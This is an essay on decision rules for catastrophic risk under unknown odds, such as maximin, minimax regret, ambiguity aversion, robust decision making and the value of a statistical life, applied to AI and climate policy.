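If the burden of proof were reversed, a frontier developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it or, on the strictest reading, before training it. Drug companies can meet a similar requirement because they test one substance for a stated use at a stated dose, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. No developer could prove that a model would never contribute to a catastrophe, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. Developers could sometimes meet a narrower demand, such as showing that a model gives novices no significant help in making a nerve agent. The standard of proof therefore matters as much as who has to meet it. Taken literally, the 1982 wording would rule out the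 models already in use, since nobody fully understands them.

### Maximin and the conditions for using it

Advocates of a strong precautionary principle have to explain why a possible catastrophe should outweigh possible benefits when nobody knows the odds of either. Many turn to *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the value of option a in state s of the world, a decision-maker finds the lowest u(a, s) for each option and picks the option with the highest such value, without using any probabilities.

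The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the maximin rule in a 2006 article with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein notes that the first might be better if it paid out 99.99999% of the time and the second almost always ended in a slap. Gardiner's example is persuasive partly because nobody knows the odds, and partly because the extra $50 is worth so little compared with a life.

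Gardiner took these features from John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend principles for a just society. Rawls thought maximin made sense in special situations rather than for decisions in general. In these situations, people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and have other options that could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept. The argument for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

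Economists objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin, since most people would accept a slightly lower guaranteed minimum for a good chance of much more. Sunstein thinks the objection fails under true Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can say whether the chance is good. The objection is stronger when people know the range of possible probabilities. If they knew the chance of disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05%, someone following maximin would ignore how low it was when deciding whether to pay to remove it.

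Gardiner's *core precautionary principle* recommends precaution when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Gardiner thought climate change qualified because the climate's complexity made the size and timing of the damage uncertain, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disputes the claim about cost, arguing that a government that followed maximin would cut emissions as fast as it could, and the resulting energy prices would probably increase unemployment and poverty. Gardiner's case is more convincing for affordable cuts than for the most drastic ones available.

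The demand for realism prevents people from using maximin against every disaster they can imagine, but it also reintroduces probability because, as Sunstein points out, calling a threat unrealistic means judging it very improbable. Gardiner therefore has to assume that people can recognize negligible probabilities even when they cannot estimate larger ones. This is plausible for some threats, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about whether the probability of disaster is negligible. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether one principle can capture people's intuitions about precaution, and suggests that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better.

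Earlier uses of maximin show how forecasts can enter an argument unnoticed. In 1983, Elster applied maximin to nuclear power, assuming that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. He also dismissed sun, wind and water as no more than "interesting side options" because the doubts about them were too great. Sunstein asks what probability Elster implicitly assumed in dismissing them. Maximin doesn't require odds for the outcomes being compared, but someone still has to decide which options and outcomes to include.

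### Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition for using maximin to establish in the case of an AI catastrophe, and sceptics of regulation give it the strongest support. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no estimate of extinction risk deserves any weight in policy, a regulator cannot dismiss the danger by citing the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. People who think forecasters have narrowed the range have less reason to use maximin, because they can use probabilities to weigh the possible outcomes.

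People could hardly accept human extinction, so the dispute is over whether it is realistic. Experts disagree about how AI could cause it, whereas the mechanism is clear for a narrower harm, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent. Gardiner's test therefore fits some severe but limited harms better than it fits extinction, which worries advocates of strict precaution most.

The condition about gains is even harder to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If a system could design weapons that no expert can design today, it could probably also find medicines that no expert can find. People who expect AI to become more capable should therefore take its worst outcomes more seriously, but they also have less basis for saying that they care little about its benefits.

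Advocates of precaution reply that a pause postpones the benefits, whereas extinction would end them forever. This reply is strong for humanity as a whole, but a patient who dies during the delay never receives the benefits. If advanced AI would be worth $4 trillion a year once it arrived, each three-month delay would cost about $1 trillion, a large sum even for a safe and patient society.

The other reply is that the condition applies to a particular precaution, not to AI in general. A permanent ban gives up every future benefit. Better protection against the theft of a model's weights gives up almost none, and tests that a developer can run while it prepares a release may also give up little. Gardiner's argument works for measures like these, provided they reduce the danger. It works for a ban only if people care little about what advanced AI could add to their lives.

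Maximin can seem trivial if it applies only to cheap precautions, since people would hardly need a principle to tell them to pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. But officials who insist on proof of the danger first do resist cheap precautions, and Gardiner's argument answers them. It helps much less with expensive precautions, which are the subject of most political disputes.

When the odds of a risk are unknown, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology would bring somewhere between a $10 million loss and a $2 billion gain a year, compared with banning it. Officials following maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would ban it. But a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss, so it would be foolish to give up a possible $2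 billion gain to avoid one, even though nobody knows the odds. If the possible loss were millions of lives, the same reasoning would favour much stronger precautions. Officials can do this weighing without probabilities, as long as they can say roughly how much better or worse one outcome is than another.

### Degrees of precaution against catastrophe

Sunstein has also proposed a *catastrophic harm precautionary principle*, which comes in several strengths. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, arranges the versions from mildest to strictest:

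- Regulators take account of catastrophes even when these are highly unlikely.
- Regulators add a margin of safety, much as a household buys insurance, and choose its size according to what it costs.
- Regulators identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

A government could follow the mildest version of the precautionary principle by studying how AI might cause a catastrophe and considering the results in its decisions, without restricting anyone. The insurance version resembles the safety margin in the EU's code, although the code lets developers choose the margin. If a government thought certain AI systems might cause extinction, the strictest version would probably require it to stop anyone from building them.

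Insuring against a catastrophe is easier to defend than trying to eliminate the risk, because insurance has a natural stopping point. A homeowner buys fire insurance, but not at any price, and does not move into a concrete bunker to eliminate the risk. Each additional precaution also tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before. Sunstein mentions experiments in which people chose rules for distributing income. Most rejected both maximizing the average and Rawls's rule, which favours the worst off, and preferred to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society might treat catastrophe similarly, though choices about income are only indirect evidence of how people would want to handle the risk of extinction.

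Sunstein has since endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the others', the options' possible gains do not differ hugely, and following it does not lead to very large losses. Farber considers maximin crude where precaution is expensive, and prefers rules that also weigh the best case.

### Precautions that carry dangers of their own

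Sunstein made a more basic objection to the strong versions of the principle in an earlier article, *Paralyzing Principle*. Every option carries risks, so a government that tried to take precautions against all of them would have to rule out every step, "including no step at all". Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but banning them might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. Advanced AI might help someone start a pandemic, but it might also help scientists stop one.

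The philosopher Daniel Steel answered this objection in 2014 by making *proportionality* part of the principle. Proportionality has two components. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

If a government justifies banning an AI system on the grounds that there is a scientifically plausible way the system could cause a catastrophe, it must also check whether the ban could plausibly cause one, by the same standard. If so, the government cannot use that version of the principle to support the ban. It could choose a different precaution, or require stronger evidence of danger from both the system and the ban. A duty to test whether models can help people make biological weapons would probably pass, since it is hard to see how the testing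 could cause a catastrophe, at least if the testers keep dangerous results secret.

Steel's defence refutes the claim that precaution always contradicts itself. It also prevents an advocate from accepting speculation about the dangers of AI while demanding proof of the dangers of banning it. But the government still has to choose the standard of evidence. Both the technology and the ban may look potentially catastrophic under a low standard. If the standard is high, it is possible that neither does, and the principle then recommends nothing. People who disagree about AI will often disagree about which standard is reasonable.

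Consistency alone does not account for the large benefits that a precaution would prevent. Sunstein calls the most valuable of these "miracles" and urges regulators to consider best cases as well as worst cases. A cure for most cancers might be as hard to predict as an AI catastrophe, so it would be odd to ignore the cure because it is uncertain while still counting the catastrophe. Gardiner's principle avoids this mistake by not applying when people care about the forgone gains, but then it gives no guidance in those cases. A defender of stronger precaution can say that losing a miracle leaves people no worse off than they are now. That is true if the miracle is a luxury, but people who will die of a disease it would have cured already face a terrible outcome.

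Maximin also gives no guidance when a precaution replaces one worst case with another that is equally bad. If a country bans advanced AI, humanity could still die out in an engineered pandemic that AI might have prevented. Extinction is possible with or without the ban, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either policy. An advocate can break the tie by calling one of the scenarios unrealistic, but this requires a judgment about likelihood, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

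Money spent on one danger is also unavailable for others. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand potential catastrophes with unknown odds, and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities of up to 90%. Removing any of them is expensive. Under maximin, the society would spend everything on the potential catastrophes, and removing even one might leave nothing for very bad events that were almost certain to happen. This is a strong argument against applying maximin separately to each danger. It is weaker if only a few dangers are realistic and grave enough to qualify, so its strength again depends largely on how strictly the government screens them.

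Sunstein nevertheless accepts strong protective measures against genuine catastrophe when the odds are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions as a result, Sunstein writes, "so be it". Excessive precaution is easier to accept when it means paying an insurance premium than when it means banning a technology that might have saved many lives.

### Ruin that spreads through a whole system

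In a 2014 working paper, the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argued that some harms do not belong in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They called such harm *ruin*, meaning damage that spreads through an entire system and from which the system cannot recover. A car crash kills only the people in the cars, but a new pathogen can multiply and reach every town. They wanted a strong precautionary principle for risks of ruin, which would forbid an action unless its proponents could show with near certainty that it was safe.

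Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate with repetition. If an activity has a chance p of causing ruin each time, and the chances are independent, the probability of ruin after n rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% a year, the probability is about 10% after a century and 63% after a thousand years. Someone who accepts each small gamble because its benefits exceed its expected harm will almost certainly be ruined if the gambles continue for long enough. A long run without an accident is limited evidence of safety. Sunstein quotes their warning that a "lack of observations of explicit harm does not show absence of hidden risks."

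Taleb and his co-authors applied the argument to genetically modified crops, which can reproduce and spread. They exempted limited use of nuclear power because they expected the damage from an accident to stay local. By the same test, different uses of AI call for different treatment. A hospital system that misreads scans harms that hospital's patients, and engineers can correct it. A model that could copy itself across computer networks, or help someone make a contagious pathogen, could cause harm that spreads. A fault in one model that thousands of services depend on could also cause harm that spreads, although people could probably recover from it.

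The distinction between local and spreading harm is useful, but the conclusion is too strong because the calculation assumes that the yearly chance of ruin never falls. The risk would build up towards certainty if developers kept releasing new systems with the same small chance of ruin each year, but not if most of the danger from AI lay in one transition to more capable systems, with a 2% chance of disaster in total. Safety research could also reduce the yearly chance over time.

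Repetition also raises the cumulative risk from existing dangers. A civilization that refuses a new technology still faces pandemics and wars every year. If AI would lower the yearly chance of ruin from those causes by more than it added, building it would be the better choice under the formula. Nobody knows whether it would. Taleb's rule resolves the question by placing the burden of proof on the developer. Treating ruin as an infinite loss would also resolve it, but would create other difficulties.

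Sunstein considers genetically modified crops a badly dated example of a potential catastrophe. Taleb could correctly reply that decades of safe harvests do not prove there is no hidden danger. But if no amount of safe experience counts as evidence, a precaution against hidden danger could never end. The European Commission's requirement to review measures as the science develops is better in this respect, though safe experience with today's AI systems would be weak evidence that much more capable ones are safe.

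### Whether the principle contradicts itself

*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) argues that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. It proves two theorems to show that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) restates and extends these theorems.

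Under the version of the principle in Peterson's first theorem, a decision-maker should choose whichever of two acts is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and should treat them as equally good if they are equally likely to do so. The theorem combines this with the requirement that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible.

Suppose that two AI policies each carry a 1% chance of extinction. The first has a 60% chance of a recession and a 39% chance of prosperity. The second has a 39% chance of a recession and a 60% chance of prosperity. The precautionary rule treats the policies as equally good because the chance of extinction is the same. But the second policy is better because it makes a recession less likely, which contradicts the rule.

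An advocate can fix this example by dropping the second part of the rule and letting ordinary benefits decide between policies with the same chance of extinction. Peterson's other theorem concerns a version without that part. It assumes, roughly, that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for a given worsening of the non-fatal ones. Someone who ranks policies by their chance of extinction and uses everything else only to break ties has to reject this assumption, because they would value lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion more than ending poverty.

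Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson's assumptions exclude the situations in which people most need the principle, such as when they cannot compare likelihoods or values. In a further reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintains that the principle has not been proved incoherent. Stewart answers much of the objection by proving similar results without assuming that people can compare every pair of events or rank every pair of options. The first conflict holds even if preferences do not form a consistent ranking. Stewart still assumes that people can specify the relevant outcomes at least roughly, so the results do not cover complete ignorance.

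*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that people who regard Peterson's conditions as requirements of rationality may conclude from the theorems that the principle is irrational, while others may conclude that its defenders should reject some of the conditions or not use the principle in certain situations. Rejecting all trade-offs seems the least attractive course, since no government could follow that policy. Peterson says the theorems do not make the principle irrelevant. They apply to rules that rank options by their chance of a fatal outcome. The Rio wording does not rank options, and European officials weigh costs openly, so neither practice depends on the rule that Peterson refutes.

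A government can accept trade-offs and still give the worst outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends views of this kind and argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown odds. The difference would matter if forecasters ever agreed that the danger from AI was, say, 1%. People who supported precautions only because the odds were unknown would then have no reason left to support them, but people who gave extra weight to the worst outcomes would still be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk.

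## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it ignores what an option could achieve if things went well. Other rules for deciding without reliable probabilities include those better outcomes, and a made-up example shows how the rules lead to different choices.

A government must choose whether to leave a new technology alone, require safeguards or ban it. The technology may prove benign, mildly harmful or catastrophic, and nobody knows the odds. The table shows the value of each outcome in arbitrary units, with a ban worth zero in every case.

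| Option | Benign | Mildly harmful | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 40 | −200 | 200 |
| Safeguards | 85 | 50 | −40 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin picks the ban, because its worst outcome is 0, against −40 for safeguards and −200 for no rule.

### Regret, pessimism and severity

An option's *regret* in a given future is the value of the best option for that future minus the option's own value. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the technology proves benign, the regret is 100 for a ban and 15 for required safeguards. If it proves catastrophic, a ban is best, and the regret is 40 for safeguards and 200 for no rule. Minimax regret therefore selects safeguards, whose largest regret is 40, compared with 100 for a ban and 200 for no rule.

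How minimax regret ranks two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose an official proposes an emergency defence programme worth −150 in the first two futures and 70 in the third. The best value in the catastrophic future rises from 0 to 70, which raises the largest regret of safeguards to 110 and leaves that of the ban at 100. The rule now selects the ban, even though the programme's own largest regret is 250. A lobby could exploit this by adding hopeless proposals to the list.

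*α-maximin* scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, with a weight of α on the worst and 1 − α on the best. At α = 1 it is the same as maximin, and at α = 0 only the best outcome counts. In the example, no rule scores 100 − 300α, safeguards score 85 − 125α and the ban scores 0. Safeguards score highest for any α between about 0.09 and 0.68, so officials could disagree widely about how pessimistic to be and still choose the same policy.

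Farber calls the use of this rule in policy "α-precaution" because it guards against losing the best case as well as suffering the worst. Officials must decide which are the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be in weighing the two. Farber likes that politicians and the public can understand these questions, because the value judgments then stay with elected or appointed officials instead of being hidden in an expert's model.

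The rule is simple because it ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. Safeguards would get the same score if their value in the mildly harmful future fell from 50 to −39. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, make this objection with two tax policies that perform alike in extreme conditions. α-maximin ranks them equally, even though one does much better in moderate conditions. Farber mentions a variant that adds a third term for the expected value of the better understood intermediate outcomes, but officials can use it only if they have probabilities for those outcomes.

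If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, the values in the third column would be −200,000, −40,000 and 0. The largest regret of safeguards would then be 40,000, compared with 100 for the ban, so minimax regret would select the ban, as maximin already does. α-maximin would also select it for any α above about 0.002. When one outcome is bad enough, the choice between these rules hardly matters. People who dispute whether maximin is the right rule for extinction might do better to dispute the numbers in the third column, including the assumption that a ban is worth zero there.

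### Aversion to unknown odds

Many people dislike unknown odds in themselves, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. In the classic experiment, one urn contains equal numbers of red and blue balls and a second contains them in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No consistent belief about the second urn explains this, since someone who thinks fewer than half its balls are red must think more than half are blue.

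Farber accepts that it may be irrational in a laboratory, where people know what the urns could contain, but thinks it can be reasonable in practice. If two models of a danger have completely different implications, experts probably don't understand the process behind it, and the truth may be something neither model includes. The equivalent in the laboratory would be that the second urn contains green balls or the experimenter doesn't pay.

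The economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a model in which decision-makers can express as much or as little of this aversion as they have. Suppose several probability distributions might be correct. A decision-maker gives each distribution i a weight μᵢ, calculates the expected value Eᵢ[u(a)] of option a under it, and then computes

V(a) = Σᵢ μᵢ φ(Eᵢ[u(a)]).

The function φ expresses the decision-maker's attitude to not knowing which distribution is right. If φ is a straight line, V ranks options by ordinary expected value. If φ flattens as values rise, a loss in expected value under one distribution counts for more than an equally large gain under another.

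In the original table, suppose one expert is sure the technology is benign, and another puts the chance of catastrophe at one-third and of a benign outcome at two-thirds. Having no rule has an expected value of 100 according to the first expert and 0 according to the second, while safeguards have expected values of 85 and about 43. A government that puts 80% of its trust in the first expert and has no ambiguity aversion will choose to have no rule, because the weighted average is 80, compared with about 77 for safeguards. If the government is ambiguity-averse and φ is the square root, it will choose safeguards, which score about 8.7, compared with 8.0 for no rule.

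The model can reproduce many attitudes, but using it requires a numerical weight for each expert. Farber concludes that it works best when people know all the possible models and are unsure only which is correct. On AI, much of the disagreement is about how far to trust each forecaster.

### Testing policies against thousands of futures

These rules all assume that someone has filled in the table. For a real policy, the table may have thousands of columns, and the most useful option may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND addressed these problems in their 2003 book on long-term policy, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Their method, *robust decision making*, uses computers to find where a policy fails so that people can improve it.

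Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the steps with Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of climate policy. The analysts first built a model of an economy in which many different users choose their energy technologies. They then listed three policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for efficient technology, and both together. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input, narrow for some, such as pre-industrial carbon dioxide levels in the air, and wide for others, such as the effect of energy costs on growth. There were far too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest.

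The analysts next found the five inputs that most affected the choice of policy. They ran each policy through the futures that these inputs produced and measured its regret in each one, to learn which conditions favored one policy over another. The combination could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and either the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by adopting them. In the last step, analysts search the whole range of inputs for futures that contradict the finding. If they find any, they redesign the policies or adjust the set of futures and repeat the analysis.

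A policy that survives this process does acceptably well in many futures but may not be the best in any. Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy with voting to explain why choosing the policy that comes first in the most futures can mislead. Suppose that 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version. This would not happen if people could vote for every option they found acceptable. Similarly, a good kind of policy should not lose just because two versions of it split the first places. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Lempert and his co-authors define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad could find no guidance on how small the regret must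 be.

The choice of rule can change the policy a great deal. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published parts. The parts included five projections of population, growth and emissions, five estimates of the damage from warming, and two climate models. They calculated the best path of emission cuts for each model, then tested every path in every model, for 10,000 combinations.

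The path with the smallest maximum regret (the minimax-regret path) reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the other candidates reached it later, and 30% only after 2100. When the researchers instead gave all the models equal probability and maximized expected welfare, the resulting policy reached net zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret path. Peak warming under the minimax-regret path averaged 2.2°C and did not exceed 2.6°C in any of the 100 models. In the worst of the 10,000 combinations, peak warming reached 5°C.

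The reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was fifteen times as great. Most of the extreme cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the policy is largely insurance against an effect that economists still dispute.

Rennels and colleagues also found that the path with the lowest average regret reached zero in 2050, which they take as a sign that the result does not depend on the worst case alone. This is weaker support than it seems, because the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare if both are measured on the same scale. The thirty-year gap between this path and the equal-probability policy therefore probably reflects the limited list of candidates or the way the study calculated regret.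 The policies also cannot change as people learn, and the researchers did not redesign them to address their weaknesses, which the full method requires.

### What has been done for AI

No published study appears to have put AI policies through thousands of simulated futures and revised them where they failed. Existing work uses a few scenarios written by hand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating progress. According to Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the OECD gives them no probabilities and does not think the evidence can rule any of them out. Xavier proposes, but has not tested, a framework for public bodies that is meant to remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. Among other things, these bodies would classify each use of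 AI partly by whether its errors could be reversed, and review their controls every three or six months.

A large simulation would need a model that connects policies to outcomes. Sarma and colleagues write that nobody has a model with validated parameters for how technical capability leads to social change. As in breakeven analysis, modelers would have to assume how much a rule reduces the danger, and their results would largely reflect that assumption.

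Even a crude test across many futures could expose a policy's weak points. Suppose a government plans to start licensing only after a clear warning. The plan fails in every future where the warning comes too late to set up licensing before the harm. Shortening the setup time removes many of those failures, but the plan still fails where the warning never comes or where licensing doesn't work. Officials would then know what else to prepare for without having to forecast the date of the harm.

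### Two claims to robustness in AI policy

Without simulations, writers on AI policy have relied on judgment to decide which measures are robust. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing. They think some investments are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a kind of system unlike today's. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if powerful AI is expected soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is not. Even that approach requires some early work, since governments need years to set up retraining programmes and find the money for better unemployment insurance.

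Sarma and colleagues do not accept that preparing too much is always the less harmful mistake. They warn that this argument, taken to extremes, can "justify almost any level of precautionary spending", and that poorly designed rules may favour large companies or hamper defensive uses of AI. They would therefore prioritise investments that are useful whatever the timing turns out to be.

A policy can hold up across different timelines and still be fragile in other ways. Sarma and colleagues also want governments to support AI research and computing infrastructure continuously, whatever those governments believe about timelines. If faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI, such support could increase the danger whether the critical date is 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they propose would not be ready in time on the shortest credible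 timelines.

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction forecasts, ask what governments should do when experts disagree about whether AI will resemble earlier technologies or become a superintelligence that people may be unable to control. They define a robust policy as one that stays helpful, or at least harmless, if its key assumptions are wrong. They do not think a compromise between the two camps would work, because a defence against one danger can worsen the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and make many services depend on the same few models.

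Their preferred strategy is *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They describe three groups of measures as "no regret" policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks, transparency from developers and technical expertise in government
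- strengthening defences directly, through early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and the use of AI by defenders.

"No regret" is slightly too strong by the table's measure, since even safeguards have a regret of 15 if the technology proves benign. Inspectors and warning systems cost money that a government could have spent elsewhere. But the regret is small, and much of this list matches that of Sarma and colleagues, so people who disagree about both the date and the nature of the danger can support many of the same measures.

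The agreement does not extend to a fourth group of policies, which includes encouraging competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That plan is reasonable for the number of regulators, which a legislature can change, but poor for open release, which is irreversible. Open release of the most capable models is not robust by their own definition, since it could do great harm if their view of AI is mistaken.

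Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that restriction is fragile too. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so limiting who may have them would require ever harsher enforcement. A society that relied on those limits would be badly exposed if someone stole or leaked a model. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into defences that work whoever has the model, such as controls on the materials for biological weapons. This is a strong argument against relying on restriction alone, but a delay before each open release would still give defenders time to prepare, even if it could not stop the technology from spreading.

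Resilience also depends on work that governments have often neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) argues that resilience can reduce AI risks without restricting what companies may release, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. If that reluctance continues, a government that chooses resilience over restrictions could end up with neither.

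### Which futures to include

All of these methods need a list of futures, and small changes to the list can reverse the result. If officials remove the catastrophic column from the original table as too far-fetched, the largest regrets become 10 for no rule, 15 for safeguards and 100 for the ban, so minimax regret selects no rule. It selects safeguards if they restore the column, and the ban if they also make the catastrophe a thousand times worse. Suppose they then add a fourth future to this last version, in which the technology would have prevented an equally terrible pandemic. In that future a ban is worth −200,000 and the other two options keep their benign values. The ban's largest regret rises to 200,100, and minimax regret selects safeguards again.

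Officials cannot include every imaginable future, so they have to leave out those that seem too unlikely. That means they still have to judge probability, as they do under Gardiner's demand that a threat be realistic. For AI, this also reopens the main dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero. Someone who agrees may want to leave this future out, while someone who fears extinction will insist on including it.

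Mogensen and Thorstad find a second way in which probabilities re-enter the analysis. If analysts favour the policy that does acceptably well in the largest share of futures, they count every future equally, which amounts to giving them all equal probability, as the principle of insufficient reason does. Ten near-copies of the same future then count ten times. Adding near-copies doesn't affect minimax regret, because the largest regret stays the same.

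Analysts could reply by testing policies against a set of probability distributions instead of a set of futures. If the evidence is too vague to make any single distribution correct, counting distributions does not mean assigning each a probability of being true. Mogensen and Thorstad think this reply may work, though they are unsure how many people it will persuade. They are much less hopeful about the usual practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

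The objection is most serious when analysts present one policy as robust and leave the reader to trust their list, and less so when they show how the answer depends on what they included. Robalino and Lempert drew a map with the probability of severe climate damage on one axis and the probability that the economy departs from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale on the other. The tax and subsidy together performed best when both probabilities were moderate or high, so officials only had to judge which region of the map they were in. That still requires a judgment about likelihood, but a much easier one than naming an exact figure, and people with quite different estimates may fall in the same region.

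## How much a small chance of extreme loss can justify spending

A policy can do acceptably well in many futures and still cost more than it is worth. To decide how much to pay for protection against a catastrophe, a government has to put a value on the lives it might save.

### What removing a 1% risk is worth

Economists infer the value of preventing a death from what people pay for small improvements in their own safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This is the *value of a statistical life*, and American agencies use a figure of about $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones (2025) applies it to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the $85,000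 that the American economy produces per person in a year. Removing the risk can be worth more than a year's income because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40.

The $100,000 figure applies only if the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the added safety would be worth $10,000. The calculation also extrapolates from evidence about small payments to much larger ones. People who would give up $1,000 for a little safety may not give up $100,000 for a hundred times as much, because each further sacrifice hurts more.

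For comparison, Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP responding to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones accepts that nothing shows 4% was the right amount.

None of this gives any weight to future generations. Longtermists often do, because a huge number of people might one day live. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today to reduce the risk, so democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a loss of $3,400 trillion, 34 times the loss from extinction assumed in the earlier breakeven example. With a loss that large, the benefits of a $10 billion rule that halved the yearly chance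 of extinction would exceed its cost even on the superforecasters' estimate.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that cost-benefit analysis can break down when a catastrophe has no clear upper limit. He compared consumption today, set at 1, with consumption C about two centuries from now, after climate damage. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

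Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve. If people know the curve's width, extreme falls in C are so rare that the average worth of an extra unit is finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for error by averaging over many possible curves, some of them very wide. The averaged curve looks almost the same in the middle but has *fat tails*, meaning the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse.

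Let y be the size of the fall in the logarithm of consumption. With n observations and prior knowledge of strength k, the probability density of a large fall shrinks roughly as y^(−(n+k)), while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows as e^(ηy). However large n is, the exponential growth eventually outpaces the shrinking density, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. Taken literally, this *dismal theorem* implies that society should give up almost everything now for any certain increase in future consumption.

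Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending. The paper keeps the numbers finite by setting a floor under consumption, which depends on how much people value the survival of civilization. If they value it at 1,000 times a year's consumption per person and η, the measure of risk aversion, is 2, the formula implies that they should pay 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of losing civilization. If they value it at 100 times a year's consumption, the figure falls to 33%. Nobody knows which valuation is right, so it remains hard to say how much to spend.

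Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong conditions. The worth of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough to make the average worth of that unit infinite. If the chance of consumption falling below a small fraction c of its present level is proportional to c^a, this average is finite when a is greater than η.

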